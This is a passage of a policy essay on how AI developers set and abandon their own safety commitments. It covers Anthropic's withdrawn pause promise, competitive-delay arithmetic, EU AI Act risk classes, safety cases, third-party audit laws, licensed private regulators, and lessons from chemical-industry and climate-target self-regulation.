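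In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal for testing its protections against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, it would build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward scheme. The company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a clear comparison, which is more than many frameworks offer. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and its summary mentions a comparison only for the biological weapons protections.

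Critics had predicted that companies would abandon their strictest promises. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

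The critics have the stronger argument about the pause. Stopping was always going to be expensive, and the promise to pause was most useful for a time when Anthropic would otherwise be reluctant to stop for that reason. Anthropic withdrew the promise when its leaders could see such a time approaching. Karnofsky says he never considered a voluntary pause a core goal of these policies, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the wrong impression. His account is candid, but customers, legislators and job applicants could rely only on what the company had published.

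The promise was at least some constraint, because otherwise it wouldn't have created the pressure that Karnofsky describes. He began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. If he is right that no frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, outsiders are better off knowing that now than relying on a promise the company would drop in an emergency.

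His argument about pressure also applies to every threshold that a company both sets and judges. Removing the penalty for an honest answer is one solution, but the company then has less reason to act on the answer.

### Why rivals make promises harder to keep

According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Such commitments are difficult because a developer bears the losses from its own delay, including some customers who go to its rivals, while much of the benefit goes to the public.

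Suppose a developer could delay a model for three months to finish its safeguards. Let H be the harm that this would prevent, D the direct cost of the delay, R the business it would lose to rivals that didn't wait, and t the developer's internalised share of the harm. Delaying alone pays only if:

t × H > D + R

If every rival delays too, nobody gains customers at anyone else's expense, and the condition becomes:

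t × H > D

Suppose a delay would prevent $4 billion of harm, cost the developer $1 billion directly and send $3 billion of its business to rivals. The public would want the delay, since business that moves between companies isn't lost to society. But the delay would pay off for a developer acting alone only if it bore more than 100% of the harm. If every developer waited, it would need to bear only a little over 25%.

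When developers bear between 25% and 100% of the harm, each would be willing to wait if the others did, but none will wait first. A binding agreement could solve that problem. If they bear less than 25%, they wouldn't want even a joint delay, so somebody would have to impose one. Karnofsky doubts that an agreement among companies would work now, because he thinks some developers close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

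Companies can protect themselves by making their standards depend on what rivals do. METR suggested this in 2023, when it first promoted such policies. A developer could continue if others were rushing ahead and it had exhausted the alternatives, including campaigning hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and governments that it was using the exception and that continuing was no longer safe. The OpenAI clause described earlier is another version of this, and lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor.

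Such clauses can lower everyone's standards without anybody breaking a rule. For example, two developers might both start with a safety level of 10, and each may drop to the level it believes the other has reached. Neither can see inside the other company, and each underestimates its rival's level by 10%. The first drops to 9, the second responds by dropping to 8.1, and the first then drops to about 7.3. The sixth drop reaches about 5.3.

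A company could plausibly underestimate a competitor's safeguards. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to assume its rivals' safeguards are weak. The conditions in OpenAI's clause limit this danger. OpenAI has to announce the change, which would at least let the competitor say that OpenAI had misjudged its safeguards.

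Anthropic's exception for a company without a significant lead has a different weakness, which is that if several developers are close together, none has such a lead, so a rule of this kind wouldn't make any of them wait. The leading developers may well be that close. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

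Competition can also raise standards. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the effect but points out that applicants may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. He also considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, so he sees limited value in getting other companies to match them.

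### Models that developers held back in 2026

Competition doesn't always stop developers from voluntarily holding back a model. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, to only a handful of trusted organisations. NDTV reported that the company was worried the model's skill at exposing security weaknesses would help criminals. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause six weeks earlier, so that promise can't explain the decision.

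Governments were behind some of the other restrictions, so a published standard isn't needed to explain them. On 12 June the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban on 30 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first, at the government's request, so that the model's capabilities could be assessed.

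In November, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

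Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delays costly, so this is real evidence that a developer can slow down without a law requiring it. But Amodei said the company had raised the standard it required before training. No model had crossed a line Anthropic published beforehand. If the company had started training in November as planned, outsiders could hardly have accused it of breaking its policy.

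The policy may still have helped indirectly, by giving safety staff more influence or making security a clearer goal. Other explanations are possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. thezvi thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious from outside.

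Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which seems to conflict with the theory that markets punish caution. But the rise doesn't show that the delay was profitable. Investors might have expected something worse, or thought that better security would reduce the risk of an expensive accident. The shares were also unusually volatile. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day, then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

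The evidence for published standards would be stronger if a developer stopped because a test result crossed a threshold it had published in advance, even though stopping was expensive and no government had asked it to. Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the November delay don't meet these conditions.

Anthropic has since made a more specific commitment. It says it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones, according to Scripps News. However, only people with access to the company's internal systems could tell whether it had waited.

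## Adding legal minimums and outside review

A company that sets its own standard can set it too low, drop it when it becomes expensive, or break it where outsiders can't see. A government can respond without imposing one threshold on every deployment. It can set legal minimums for dangerous uses only, approve each company's safety plan, require independent audits, or license private organisations to regulate on its behalf.

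| Design | Who writes the standard | Who approves it | Who checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimums by class of use | The government writes the minimum, and the deployer can promise more | The legislature approves the minimum | Often the company, subject to inspection | Wasted or missing precautions when a use lands in the wrong class |
| Approved safety case | The company | A regulator | The same regulator | Specialist staff and delay |
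| Third-party audit | The company | Usually nobody | An auditor, usually one the company hires | Fees, and access to company secrets |
| Licensed private regulator | The government chooses the outcome, and the private regulator writes the detailed rules | The government approves the regulator | The private regulator | Fees, plus the cost of supervising the regulators |

### Minimums for dangerous uses

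The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. In July 2026 an amending law postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems and added new bans, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The classes and dates are now roughly these:

| Class | Example | What the Act demands | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, and AI for making child sexual abuse material | Nobody may do it | February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the new bans |
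| High-risk, listed uses | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, testing, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products | A medical device that recommends drug doses | Much the same, alongside the product's own safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency only | A bank's customer-service assistant | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 |
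| Everything else | A spam filter | Nothing specific | – |

These minimums are mostly duties, with few thresholds that a system must meet. The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to state that level in the instructions, so the supplier still declares the number. For most of the listed uses, the supplier also checks its own compliance. It can also decide that its system is not high-risk, for instance because the system does only a narrow procedural task, as long as it documents its reasons.

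The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A business using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

Companies may struggle to tell which risk class their systems are in. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps businesses adopt AI, assessed 106 business systems against the draft Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40%. Legislators have changed the text since then, so the unclear share may now be smaller.

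### How much depends on classification

In the earlier three-use example, with harm weights of 1, 1 and 10, self-set standards lost about 13.5/c on average when the deployer in the dangerous use bore only a tenth of the harm and so chose a safety level of 1/c.

Now suppose the government requires a level of at least 8/c for the dangerous use and leaves the others alone. The deployer does exactly what the law demands, and society's loss from that use falls to:

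(c/2)(8/c − 10/c)² = 2/c

The low-harm uses still lose only 0.005/c each, so the average loss is about 0.67/c. But if the government puts one low-harm use in the dangerous class by mistake, that deployer has to buy eight times as much safety as its use needs. The mistake costs 24.5/c and uses up nearly all of the advantage over a uniform rule:

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Self-set standards alone | 13.5/c |
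| Uniform rule | 9/c |
| Minimum of 8/c for the high-harm use | 0.67/c |
| The same, with one low-harm use wrongly included | 8.8/c |
| The same, with the high-harm use wrongly left out | 13.5/c |
| The same, with both mistakes | 21.7/c |

If e is the chance of putting any given use in the wrong class, the expected average loss is:

(0.67 + 29.2e)/c

If the government misclassifies 10% of uses, the loss is about 3.6/c, still much lower than under the uniform rule. The two losses are equal when it misclassifies about 29%. The minimum can be fairly rough. If the government set it at 5/c, half the ideal level, and classified every use correctly, the average loss would be only 4.2/c. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on classifying uses than on refining the minimum.

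Regulators will easily learn when a legal minimum is too strict, because the companies affected will complain. The owner of a recipe website, for example, will object to meeting hospital standards. But a company that deploys AI for a dangerous use the law has missed has every reason to keep quiet, so regulators should look hardest at companies that have exempted themselves.

### Approving a company's own safety case

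In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator of a British offshore installation write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has identified the major hazards and controls them. Britain adopted the idea in 1992, and the regulator must now accept an operator's safety case before the operator can run an installation.

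The operator writes the safety case but can't freely choose how safe to be. It must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also generally treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death as the most any worker should face, so the tailored plans are subject to something close to a universal limit.

An AI regulator with the power to refuse a framework could send it back over phrases such as "may consider pausing". In 2025, it could also have asked OpenAI whether its misalignment safeguards depended on a model's autonomy, a question that was instead disputed after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But for catastrophic misuse, it would lack the kind of failure records that offshore inspectors can use.

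The other constraint is staff. A government could charge AI companies for reviews, as the offshore regulator charges operators, but it would still need to find the specialists. It may be able to find enough for a handful of frontier developers. But if 20,000 ordinary deployers each filed a case that took 30 person-days to review, the first round would occupy about 2,700 inspectors for a year, and a system like a bank's fee assistant doesn't justify that much effort.

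Approval can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it riddled with errors. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had endorsed the work without examining it properly.

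### Third-party audits

An agency that approves a safety case judges the company's plan, while an auditor usually judges whether the company followed it, using information that the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of such audits for the most advanced developers. Auditors would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and examine a model's internals, training records and the allocation of computing power.

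The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1, the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and mostly concerns particular systems. At level 2, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. They concede that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, though at level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

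They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change, since an update can make an audit misleading within days. That would suit the bank, whose supplier can replace the model without asking it. Several of the listed authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and might gain business from compulsory audits, though companies would struggle to find qualified auditors outside such organisations.

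An audit helps most by making a breach harder to hide. In the earlier example, the bank had only a 10% chance of losing money for breaking its promise. If auditors compare the bank's conduct with its promise every year and have an 80% chance of finding the breach, and the chance that someone then acts stays at 50%, the overall chance rises to 40%. Potential losses of £250,000, rather than £1 million, would then be enough to deter the bank from skipping its tests to save £100,000.

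However, that calculation assumes an honest auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real figures were often higher. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

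A government could copy this arrangement for AI, at least where a second auditor can repeat the measurement. That auditor could easily rerun a sample of the bank's questions about fees, but would find it much harder to recheck another auditor's opinion of a developer's safety culture.

### Why an audit of an empty standard proves little

Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework that it "may" test for dangerous capabilities and "may" delay a release. Even a flawless auditor with full access would find no breach, because the developer hasn't promised to do either. Yet the developer could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent safety audit.

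A pass is informative only if safe companies are more likely to get one than unsafe companies:

odds of being safe after a pass = odds before × (chance that a safe company passes / chance that an unsafe company passes)

If a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a demanding standard passes 90% of safe companies and 10% of unsafe ones, then a company that passes has a 90% probability of being safe. If the standard is empty, every company passes and the probability stays at 50%, however careful the auditor is.

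Brundage and colleagues would partly avoid this problem by having auditors judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. Auditors would also choose their own measurements instead of accepting the company's. But an auditor that decides what counts as good enough is starting to act as a regulator, so it matters who appointed it.

### The first audit laws

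According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois became the third American state to regulate large AI developers in this way on 6 July 2026, after California and New York, and went further than either by requiring annual audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise resembles California's SB 53.

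From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make them available only on its own premises and restrict note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Skipping the audit is itself a violation, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for later violations.

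Illinois law sets no acceptable level of risk, so it doesn't stop a developer from adopting an empty standard. The auditor must report whether the developer kept to its own limits, but doesn't have to judge whether those limits are adequate. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and may redact the copy of the audit report it gives to the attorney general. Still, the audit could expose internal failures that outsiders would otherwise hear about only from a whistleblower.

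California chose a voluntary scheme, in which no company has to hire an outside verifier. The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating these "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency will develop procedures for suspending organizations that breach proper standards or misrepresent their work. If somebody later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

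Unlike the Illinois law, SB 813 isn't limited to frontier developers, so the bank or the pharmacy chain could commission an audit and show it to a court. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. The final law replaced the commission with working groups that help identify standards, so the audits are less comparable unless the groups agree on common tests.

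A second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, but apparently can as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction.

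The agency that will run the register estimated that a 2025 draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors covered the full cost through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fees that high would keep out small auditors, who are the most likely to work for small deployers.

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported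 that Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have some legal effect through deception law, because a company that falsely tells customers an outside auditor checks its controls would risk legal action.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would license several private regulators and require each company to buy regulation from one of them. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, check their clients and compete to find the best way of achieving the outcome. A regulator whose clients missed the outcome could lose its licence.

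A company would still have some choice of rules, but it would no longer decide how safe its deployments must be. A private regulator could also pay engineers more than a government can and change its tests without waiting for a legislature.

Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that earns a certificate is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. In the model above, this protection would reduce the developer's already small share of the harm, so the public would depend almost entirely on the certifier. The public would gain a great deal if the certifier required a level of 8/c, but if it accepted 1/c, the developer would get legal protection for doing what it would have done anyway.

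The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would make outside review compulsory for very large frontier developers. A federal official would license verification organisations, and each of these developers would have to retain one for continuing assessment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would assess whether a framework is adequate when the developer follows it properly, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, so an empty framework ought to fail.

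The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. The developer described earlier would lose $50 million by delaying a model. If it were certain to pay the maximum penalty, a single violation would have to last 50 days to cost as much as the delay. If it had only a 10% chance of paying, the violation would have to last 500 days for the expected penalty to match that loss.

Fathom, which promotes independent verification and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke their licences. Competition is also a danger, because companies may prefer the verifier that asks for the least. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and American regulators had officially recognised the main ones. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found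 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Revoking licences works only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. It can do this for medication errors by counting wrong doses, but catastrophes are too rare to count this way. Suppose a bad verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a good verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the bad verifier would still have a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the good one. The government would therefore need to inspect verifiers' work rather than wait for results, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to bring in from outside.

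If only a few developers need assessing, it might be simpler for the government to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But it criticises a proposed framework under which government testers couldn't block a release and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Such a scheme would depend on the agency being well staffed.

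The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a redraft that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text isn't out yet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

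OpenAI has backed mandatory third-party reviews, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for frontier safety laws, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of those laws uncertain.

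### A voluntary code without penalties

Other industries have tried arrangements like these long enough to produce results. The chemical industry's main American trade association adopted the Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt common principles and codes of practice on issues such as pollution and accident prevention. The association had no effective penalty for members that ignored them, and no outsider checked whether members complied.

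*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The comparison adjusted for each facility's size and industry and for the toxicity of the chemicals. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

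In a later study of plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. But in a companion paper, they found that joining reduced accidents by about 69%. A company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions. The model predicts this contrast when the internalised share differs between harms, although other explanations are possible.

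Responsible Care resembles the White House accord more than a single company's safety framework, because its members shared one text. The lesson about penalties probably applies well to AI. Researchers can't repeat the emissions comparison, though, because no government collects yearly data on AI harms that would let them compare signatories with other developers. AI developers are also fewer and more closely watched than chemical companies were, which may make it harder for the worst performers to hide behind the others.

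### Compulsory planning

Massachusetts required companies to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, and the results looked impressive but had no proper comparison group. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provided one, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants in the fourteen American states with laws of this general kind to changes at plants elsewhere. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more and were more likely to adopt measures that prevented pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years.

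This is the most encouraging evidence for laws like SB 53, because it suggests that requiring plans can change behaviour even when the government doesn't set the target. The fading effect suggests that plants made the easy improvements first, so a law that relies on planning may need stricter requirements later.

There are two reasons to expect less from planning in AI. First, some of the plants' changes paid for themselves, whereas a safeguard against bioweapons mostly adds to a developer's costs. Second, the plants had to report their releases publicly, in pounds, every year. However, a plant that used less than a certain amount of a chemical didn't have to report it. In a separate paper, Bennear (2008) estimated that such gaps could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts. The planning results carry over best to ordinary deployers such as the pharmacy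 chain, which could report its failure rates for each job and would save money by preventing bad payments.

### Targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets are a closer match for self-declared AI commitments, because each company picked its own number and date. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies whose targets for reducing greenhouse-gas emissions ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% failed, and the other 31% stopped mentioning them without reporting the outcome. If all of that last group failed, the total failure rate would be 40%.

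Few people seem to have noticed. The researchers found press coverage of only three of the failures. Neither failing nor going quiet led to a significant fall in a company's share price, worse press or lower environmental ratings. Yet companies had enjoyed better press and better ratings when they announced the targets. A company could collect the reward at the start and pay almost nothing at the end. (Some of the successes may also owe something to the pandemic, which cut travel and production in 2020.)

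Watchdogs did notice when xAI removed its limit on dishonesty and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But a bank or pharmacy chain that quietly stopped publishing its assistant's failure rate would probably go unnoticed, like the companies with the climate targets.

An audit might not help, because an auditor who checks only the current standard has no reason to mention last year's. A legal minimum could be very modest here, leaving the deployer free to choose its own failure rate and requiring it only to publish the result on the promised date or say publicly that it has abandoned the promise.
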